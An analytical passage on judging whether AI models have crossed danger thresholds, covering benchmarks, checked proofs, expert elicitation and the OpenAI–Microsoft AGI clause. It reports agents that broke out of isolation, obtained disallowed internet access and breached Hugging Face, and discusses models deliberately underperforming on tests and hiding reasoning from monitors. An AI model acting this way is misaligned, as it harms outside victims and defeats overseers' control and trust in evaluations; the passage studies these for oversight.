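Progress on three of the four measures had accelerated. The best description used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and another for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate.

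WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training may not have focused on these conditions. The researchers also had only about a year of earlier data, so they could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models heavily because a computer can easily check the answers. The study is good evidence of faster progress in these fields, but much weaker evidence about laboratory work or persuasion.

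A judge should be cautious when recent data seem to show that progress has accelerated. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations early. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would raise a 10% prior probability of acceleration to only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or about 23%. They recommend using the method to decide what to investigate.

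### How the inference fails

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data, a model that answered all of those correctly and half of the rest would score 60% instead of 50%. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a leak in any one of them. But newer models have had more chances to see old questions, so widespread leaks could also make progress look faster than it is.

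Developers can raise a model's score without leaked test questions by training it on tasks that resemble the test. The model does get better at those tasks, but its score becomes a worse guide to its other abilities. Developers' figures also tend to be slightly high. Donahue reports that across 180 comparisons, developers' figures averaged 1.13 percentage points higher than outsiders'.

An error that small matters more when a benchmark is nearly saturated, meaning the best models score close to 100%. Under the formula for the index, a rise from 97% to about 98% changes a model's estimated capability roughly ten times as much as the same rise from 50%. Saturation can also hide how capable a model is, as with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Mythos scored 94.5% on a test of graduate-level science and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so those tests were a poor measure of how far ahead it was.

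A single index can mislead when a model's abilities are uneven, even if every score is accurate. Meta's Muse Spark had almost the same overall score as Claude Opus 4.5 on Donahue's index, and it beat the newer Opus 4.6 on 10 of 19 benchmarks, with large leads on images and health. But it trailed Opus 4.6 on tasks that require a model to work alone, which matter more for a threshold on autonomous hacking. An index limited to the relevant skill can help. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks to assess Mythos Preview and concluded that it was a major advance in developing exploits.

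Weak capability elicitation is particularly dangerous under the pre-frontier rule because a developer who makes little effort on the preliminary tests could exempt a strong model from full testing. METR therefore asks developers in its template to try several harnesses and check the transcripts for simple failures.

A model might also recognise a test and do worse on it. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility for Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts plan biological work. The experts' scores rose by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial, but the samples were small, so the dip could also be noise.

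An index can help detect this kind of underperformance if it affects only the dangerous tests. The judge can use the model's general scores to predict how it should do on a test of weapons knowledge, and treat a large shortfall as a reason to investigate. If the model underperformed equally on every test, its index score would fall too, and the judge would see no shortfall.

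## Using outputs, incidents and the absence of reports

If a system has already done what the threshold describes, a judge has less need to predict its ability from other test scores. One success shows that the system has the ability under some conditions, provided the judge can trace the success to the system. A failure shows much less, partly because the task may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the hacking benchmark ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had answered correctly before July 2026. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's authors that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and failing on those programs is no sign of weakness.

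### What a checked proof establishes

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had released ten results with such proofs in August, and Taylor noted that anyone could download and verify them in minutes.

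Less than half of the October release is protected by Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42%. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

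A developer's confidence in its model's output is a poor substitute for checking it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems set by leading mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

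Even a Lean proof guarantees only the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the paper, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains. For example, a theorem about a class of objects could be trivially true because a mistake in the definition means that no object fits it.

A correct result may also have been published already. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the list had missed. This showed that GPT-5 could search the literature, not that it could do original mathematics.

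### What it leaves open about the model

A proof is valid whoever wrote it, so checking it doesn't establish how much people helped. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model produced the mathematical arguments for the August results, and that staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. In October, OpenAI claimed that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem.

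Sutherland's caution is reasonable for any single result. But for the release as a whole, the main alternative to the model having done most of the work is that people secretly solved hundreds of open problems across many fields, which is much less plausible. People could still have given hints or chosen problems that suited the model.

Some mathematicians suspect that the model did more than OpenAI described. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and these mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of them. They suggest that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

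The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 families of results counts as one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%. This figure is rough because some results are partial solutions, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. A 9% rate would easily meet a threshold for sometimes solving open problems, but not one for solving them reliably.

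OpenAI has not published the problems that the model failed to solve, although Sutherland has asked for them. They would help outsiders see where the model is weak. The October release was still an improvement on the one in August, when OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each solution. As Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many times it had spent that much without finding a solution.

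Selection can also hide human work. If a model produces a claimed solution to each of the 4,000 problems and experts pick out the correct ones, the experts supply an important part of the ability. Lean can do this sorting automatically, but only for results that someone has formalised.

The reported computing time depends on which attempts it includes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If this average leaves out failed attempts, and each failed attempt used as much computing as a success, the total is 3 × 4,000/372, or about 32 hours per family of results.

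An equally valid proof can take far more resources. In September, OpenAI announced that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, that effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the proof would still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

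Most danger thresholds concern fields where results are hard to check. Software is a partial exception, because a program's maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real. Taylor thinks verification is lagging in engineering, biotechnology and defence. For example, confirming that a model had designed a working pathogen would require laboratory work.

### What the Hugging Face breach shows

Incidents can show abilities that nobody set out to demonstrate. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said the model was its own, an admission that hurt its reputation for safety.

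Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Anyone assessing the case therefore has accounts from the victim, the developer and outside investigators, although the investigators got their transcripts from OpenAI.

METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, The Decoder reports. For this breach, the published answers are fairly detailed:

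- About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, including turning off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.
- OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack.
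- The agents mainly responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

An outsider can conclude that a large group of these agents, with reduced safeguards and a lot of computing power, could find unknown flaws in a real company's systems and break in without human direction. This is good evidence that the agents meet part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, but the words "many" and "hardened" are too vague to determine whether they meet the rest.

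The breach is much weaker evidence about what one agent can do. OpenAI believes that the agents got much further by pooling their work than any of them might have alone. Running many agents also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If 20,000 independent agents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The real agents shared discoveries, so they were not independent, but the calculation shows that a serious breach is possible even if each agent has a tiny chance of success. A low success rate per agent would not be very reassuring if the threshold concerned attackers who could afford to run thousands of agents.

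The breach also does not establish what a customer could do with GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model drove most of the attack, although OpenAI says Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits. METR thought Sol's usual classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this.

The outside investigation also had limits. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. These problems make the account of the reasoning of the agents under investigation less certain, but hardly affect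 the conclusion that those agents broke in.

### When the absence of reports counts

An incident occurs only if a model is able to do something harmful, attempts it, and its safeguards fail to stop it. A more capable model that behaved better might cause no incidents, so a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

The absence of reports counts against a crossing only to the extent that a crossing would have produced some. Let C again mean that the model has crossed the threshold, and let d be the probability that outsiders would have heard a credible report by now if it had. Assuming that no credible report would appear otherwise:

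P(C | no reports) = P(C) × (1 − d) / [P(C) × (1 − d) + P(not C)]

If d is 0, silence changes nothing. If d is 1, silence rules out a crossing. A judge can estimate d by multiplying three probabilities: that someone or something uses the ability, that somebody notices and recognises it, and that the news then reaches the public. This table uses invented values and a prior probability of 0.30:

| Model and ability | Used | Noticed | Made public | d | Probability of a crossing after silence |
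|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely released, ability that users would show off | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 4% |
| Used only inside its company | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Widely released, weapons ability behind safeguards | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 29% |

Silence is strong evidence against the ability in the first case because millions of people could find it and would want to talk about it. Silence is weak evidence for the internal model because few people use it and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. Wide release doesn't help much in the third case, because safeguards block most attempts and anyone who succeeded would have reason to hide it. METR also argued from absence in a May 2026 review, discussed in the worked case. A developer's own silence needs the separate calculation given earlier, because the developer may already know whether the system has the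 ability.

The Hugging Face breach suggests how easily a company can miss what its own models are doing. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, and OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The public first heard of the breach from Hugging Face, so if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, their behaviour might have taken much longer to become public.

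The value of d also rises with time. If a crossing had a 20% chance of producing a public report each month, a month without a report would lower a prior of 30% to about 26%, and a year without one would lower it to about 3%. The absence of reports about a model released last week is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

Soon after the release of the October manuscripts, thezvi used an argument of this kind to conclude that the model must be good at verifying its work. Many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, thezvi reasoned, and would have found a lot more by then. Their motivation raises d, but many of the papers run to over 100 pages and some are hard even for specialists to follow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his area and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. He expected acceptance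 to take time, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

It is also unclear how many of the early errors outsiders found. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit uncovered the problems behind the first withdrawals and revisions, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the three withdrawals. If OpenAI is right, those corrections are weak evidence of how quickly mathematicians find mistakes in the papers. A year without further corrections would be much better evidence that the papers are correct, at least for those that specialists had read.

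## Weighing the judgement of staff and outside experts

A developer's staff see far more of a model than outsiders who check its proofs or wait for incident reports. They use it every day, often months before release, and can describe how much it has changed their work. For a threshold on the pace of AI research, their estimates may be the most direct evidence an outsider can get. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, even when they have no reason to exaggerate.

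### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a randomised trial that they ran at METR. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The trial measured:

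change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI (1/0.80), but they had worked about 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19).

The developers' time forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. They were wrong about the difference AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody does the same task both ways. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

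The slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) already called it a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The more lasting finding is that experienced people got even the direction of the effect wrong, although they had just done the work and had no product to sell. Employees of an AI company face the same difficulty, and many also own shares in it.

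### Why the later trial probably understates the gain

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI had cut the returning developers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of a small slowdown.

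METR thinks the real gains were probably larger. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more of them refuse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long each task took.

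Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, but the average across all ten is (7 × 10% + 3 × 60%)/10, or 25%.

METR considers its data only very weak evidence of how large the gain is. It is looking at shorter, better-paid trials, and at assigning each developer to work either with AI or without it throughout. The second change would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would probably deter even more of them from taking part.

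### What 349 technical workers reported

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

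Speed and value differ because AI makes some tasks easy enough that people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI has no effect on the rest of the week, the apparent speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. But the person might not have built the website without AI, and it might add almost nothing to the value of their work. Anyone judging whether a system has crossed a threshold on AI research should therefore prefer answers about value to answers about speed.

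Even those answers are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively believes they were more realistic than the others, but they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see finished work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

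The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That was during the first trial, in which a different group of developers also wrongly believed AI was helping them.

The second trial probably understates the gains and the survey probably overstates them, so the typical individual gain around the start of 2026 was plausibly between very little and a doubling. This range is too wide to settle whether most thresholds have been crossed. METR recommends that AI companies put questions about value to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more objectively than the people doing the work. Companies' own staff surveys, such as the ones Anthropic runs, have mostly been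 smaller and less detailed.

### Why individual gains don't add up

Even a perfect survey of individuals would not show how much faster the whole company was working. Suppose it takes 100 days to develop and test an improvement to a model: 40 to write code, 35 to run experiments on the company's computers, and 25 to decide what to try and interpret the results. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the 40 days become 10 and the total falls to 70, so the company works only about 1.4 times as fast (100/70). Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 60 days, so faster coding alone could never double the company's pace.

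Averaging the gains that staff report can also overstate the laboratory's overall gain when the steps run side by side. Suppose a laboratory can write the code for 20 experiments a week, run 30 and interpret 40. It completes 20, because coding is the bottleneck. If AI quadruples coding capacity to 80, the laboratory completes 30, because computing power is now the bottleneck. If the 60% of staff who write code report a fourfold gain and the rest report none, the survey average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.8, but the laboratory's output has risen only 1.5-fold.

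Companies can respond to a new bottleneck. If this one used its extra coding capacity to make experiments more efficient, so that the same computers could handle 45 a week, it would complete 40, double its original output. It could also move programmers to other work or buy more computers. These changes take time, so staff are likely to overestimate the company's pace by the largest margin soon after a new model arrives.

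Individual estimates can also be too low because, as METR notes, they leave out research that AI systems do on their own and any gains from reorganising the company around AI. An outsider who can question a company should therefore ask which step now limits the pace of its research, and how long a complete research cycle takes compared with a year earlier.

### Structured ways to ask several experts

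Outside experts know less about a company's models than its staff do, but they usually have less at stake. When several of them discuss a question together, the most senior or confident person often has too much influence on the answer. Most versions of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates, are designed to prevent this.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator puts the same question to each expert separately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. The experts can revise their answers, and the process repeats for two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous and to change one's mind. But experts may also move towards the middle to avoid being outliers, so their final agreement doesn't prove they are right.

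The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the private estimates but lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees all the answers and discusses the differences. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these without asking for a consensus.

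Discussion is most helpful when experts have understood the question differently. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 5%, 20% and 60% that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. They discover that the first had assumed the model's safeguards were on, while the third had assumed a skilled operator would help it. Once they agree on the conditions, they answer 15%, 20% and 35%. The average falls only from 28% to 23%, but the remaining disagreement is about the model rather than the wording of the question.

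### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Both methods usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. He asks them "seed" questions. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

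The expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To calculate it, the organiser compares the share of true answers in each band, sᵢ, with the expected share, pᵢ. For n questions, the quantity 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because someone could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be of any use. The weight is proportional to:

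calibration × information

Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, here 0.05, get no weight. In this invented example, three experts have answered ten seed questions and then estimated the probability that AI has doubled a company's pace of progress:

| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight | Probability of a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 64% | 10% |
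| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 36% | 30% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% | 90% |

The combined probability is 43% with equal weights and about 17% with Cooke's weights (0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 30%). Expert C sounds the most certain and gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them.

With only ten seed questions, the weights are sensitive to luck. If one of the two answers above B's range had fallen just inside it, B's calibration would have equalled A's, and the combined probability would have been 22%. The seed questions also need to resemble the real one, because an expert who predicts benchmark scores well may have no special insight into how a company's research is organised. The result of METR's first trial would have been an excellent seed question before it was published, but most AI experts now know it.

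### How experts' recent forecasts turned out

Becker and colleagues at METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict how AI would affect the time developers took in their trial, before the experts could know the result. They gave the experts detailed information about the trial and offered to pay them more for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers actually took 19% longer, so both groups were further off than the developers themselves had been. Asking 88 experts didn't help, because most of them wrongly predicted that AI would save time.

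On test scores, experts have made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists and for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%.

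These are only a few questions, but they suggest that a judge shouldn't apply the same correction to every expert forecast. Experts who underestimate how quickly AI will pass a test may still overestimate how much it will help people at work. A threshold on hacking skill is more like the tournament's questions about test scores, while a threshold on the pace of research is more like the question about METR's trial.

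The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task but only by 2116 for every occupation, even though occupations consist of tasks. Anyone judging a claim that "experts expect" some capability by a certain date needs to see the exact question.

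### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, one of the most valuable contracts in AI depended on a judgement of this kind. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI itself. An unofficial copy of a news item, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), reports that the 2019 contract later became public as a trial exhibit. The contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

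OpenAI had the power to decide when it had reached AGI, and VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that the decision belonged to the six members of its non-profit board. Anthony Casey, a law professor, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. The arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI prematurely, because doing so would have freed its best technology from Microsoft's licence. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about this. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", and that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer.

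The companies also reportedly agreed on a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. According to that summary, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to meet both.

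Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence but is a poor proxy for it. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular but limited product, or lose money on a highly capable one that cost too much to run. The reported wording also concerned the ability to generate profits, so the companies could have argued about forecasts long before there were any profits. At the time, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

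In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would no longer have the final say on whether it had reached AGI. An "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, would last until 2032 regardless.

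The announcement did not define AGI, give the panel's criteria or name its members. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* also criticised the absence of public standards and independent oversight. The following February, a joint statement from Microsoft and OpenAI said the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, so the panel would apparently have had a definition to work from. But the statement didn't reveal it, so outsiders could not have checked a verdict against it. A panel assessing a model like Astra without agreed criteria would have had to choose which of the two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores to count.

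The panel could also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. This protected Microsoft against a false declaration, but if OpenAI had built AGI and preferred not to announce it, perhaps to avoid regulation, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

The clause ended before anyone tested it. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would be capped in total and continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but lost its exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, conclude that the clause is gone. The companies had replaced a capability threshold with dates and a payment cap, which an accountant can check.

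### Technology readiness assessments

Engineers have a more disciplined way to judge a technology from documents, using the scale of technology readiness levels that NASA developed in the 1970s. The scale now runs from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the complete system has worked in actual operations. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 7 it works in the environment where people will use it.

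American defence programmes use these levels in formal assessments. A team independent of the programme identifies the critical technologies, which are the new or unproven ones the system depends on. The programme's managers give the team test reports, designs and other records, and the team rates each technology against the written description of each level. It then explains its ratings in a report. A high average rating would be weak evidence that an aircraft is on track, because one immature component can delay the whole aircraft.

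These teams often don't run any tests themselves, much like someone judging an AI model from a system card. But they know what each level requires before they see the evidence, and most levels refer to an event that either happened or didn't, such as a successful demonstration in a particular environment. Two teams with the same records can still disagree about whether a test environment was realistic enough, but that is a much narrower disagreement than one about whether a system is intelligent.

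Several groups have tried to adapt readiness levels to AI. In 2021, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed rating a technology separately for each degree of generality. For example, machine translation of ordinary text between two common languages might be at level 9, while translation of any language in any setting is much lower. Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the levels for machine-learning systems, with a review at each stage and the option to return a system to an earlier one. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that rate both how general a system is and how well it performs compared with skilled adults, but they left open which tests to use.

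Readiness levels are better suited to measuring general progress than to judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The high levels require reliability, but as discussed earlier, a model that usually fails could cross a cyber threshold while still being far from ready as a commercial product.

### When a panel is worth having

The main argument for a panel is that it takes the decision away from the party that profits from it. Siegler, a technology writer, called the old arrangement a huge conflict of interest and thought the panel gave the decision a better structure. But he also asked who would sit on it and how they could define AGI when nobody else could. A panel can also combine skills that no single expert has, such as knowledge of hacking, statistics and how AI laboratories work.

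Averaging several opinions reduces error too, but by less than people often expect. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the error in the average of n experts is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If nine experts' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of a third of σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the experts have all read the same system card, it is about three-quarters of σ. Even a thousand such experts would only reduce it to about 0.71σ, so a panel gains more from a member who uses different evidence than from several who share the same sources.

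People who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have often worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. Excluding all of them would leave a panel that might not understand the evidence. It is usually better to include some, publish their interests and keep them in the minority. Panels are also slow, and if a verdict takes six months, the developer may already have replaced the model.

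A panel can make a vague question look settled. If its members never agreed on what "AGI" or "severe" meant, a five-to-four vote may show only which definition was more popular. The parties should agree on the wording, the criteria and the panel's members before anyone declares that a threshold has been crossed. The panel should also be able to start a review itself, collect private estimates before any discussion, and publish its reasons and any dissent.

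Companies that can't agree on such terms can tie their payments to dates instead, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Regulators have less freedom to use dates, because a model can become dangerous before any date they choose.

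## Relying on reviewers who have seen confidential evidence

The evidence needed to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold is often confidential. Developers sometimes show it to an outside reviewer under a nondisclosure agreement, and the reviewer publishes a conclusion. The public relies on that conclusion without seeing the evidence, much as shareholders rely on a financial auditor's opinion.

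### What a reviewer adds to the developer's word

A reviewer who only reads the developer's evidence will catch different errors from one who also tests the model. In the earlier invented example, the developer says "not crossed" about 785 of 1,000 models and is wrong about 120 of them. Its tests missed the crossing in 75 of those cases, and in the other 45 the developer detected the crossing and denied it.

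Suppose a reviewer reads the developer's internal results and catches 80% of the dishonest denials, because the results contradict them, but only 20% of the honest mistakes, because the results contain the same mistakes. The reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of the true denials. The reviewer would then endorse 69 false denials and about 632 true ones, so an endorsement would lower the probability of a crossing from 15% to about 10%. If the reviewer also tested the models and caught 60% of the honest mistakes instead of 20%, the probability would fall to about 6%.

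Readers still have to trust that the developer handed over genuine and complete material, and that the reviewer understood it and was free to report its findings.

### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to be dangerous, either by automating AI research or by letting models copy themselves and run outside human control. Test scores alone could not support this conclusion, because a model might deliberately underperform. METR therefore used AI to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. But a lack of such signs is reassuring only if OpenAI had not trained the model to leave them out of its reasoning, and METR could not observe the training.

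METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm. OpenAI's answers, METR reported, increased its confidence that the test results were not misleading. METR later sent Anthropic a similar checklist and published its text in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that:

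- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability;
- it had no known reason to think the model's visible reasoning looked misleadingly innocent;
- the model did not do unusually large amounts of hidden computation between visible words;
- nobody had seen the model play dumb at any point in training;
- METR's access was good enough to roughly match the best performance seen inside the company.

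Each item describes a way a reassuring test result could be wrong. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that more people could notice a false one.

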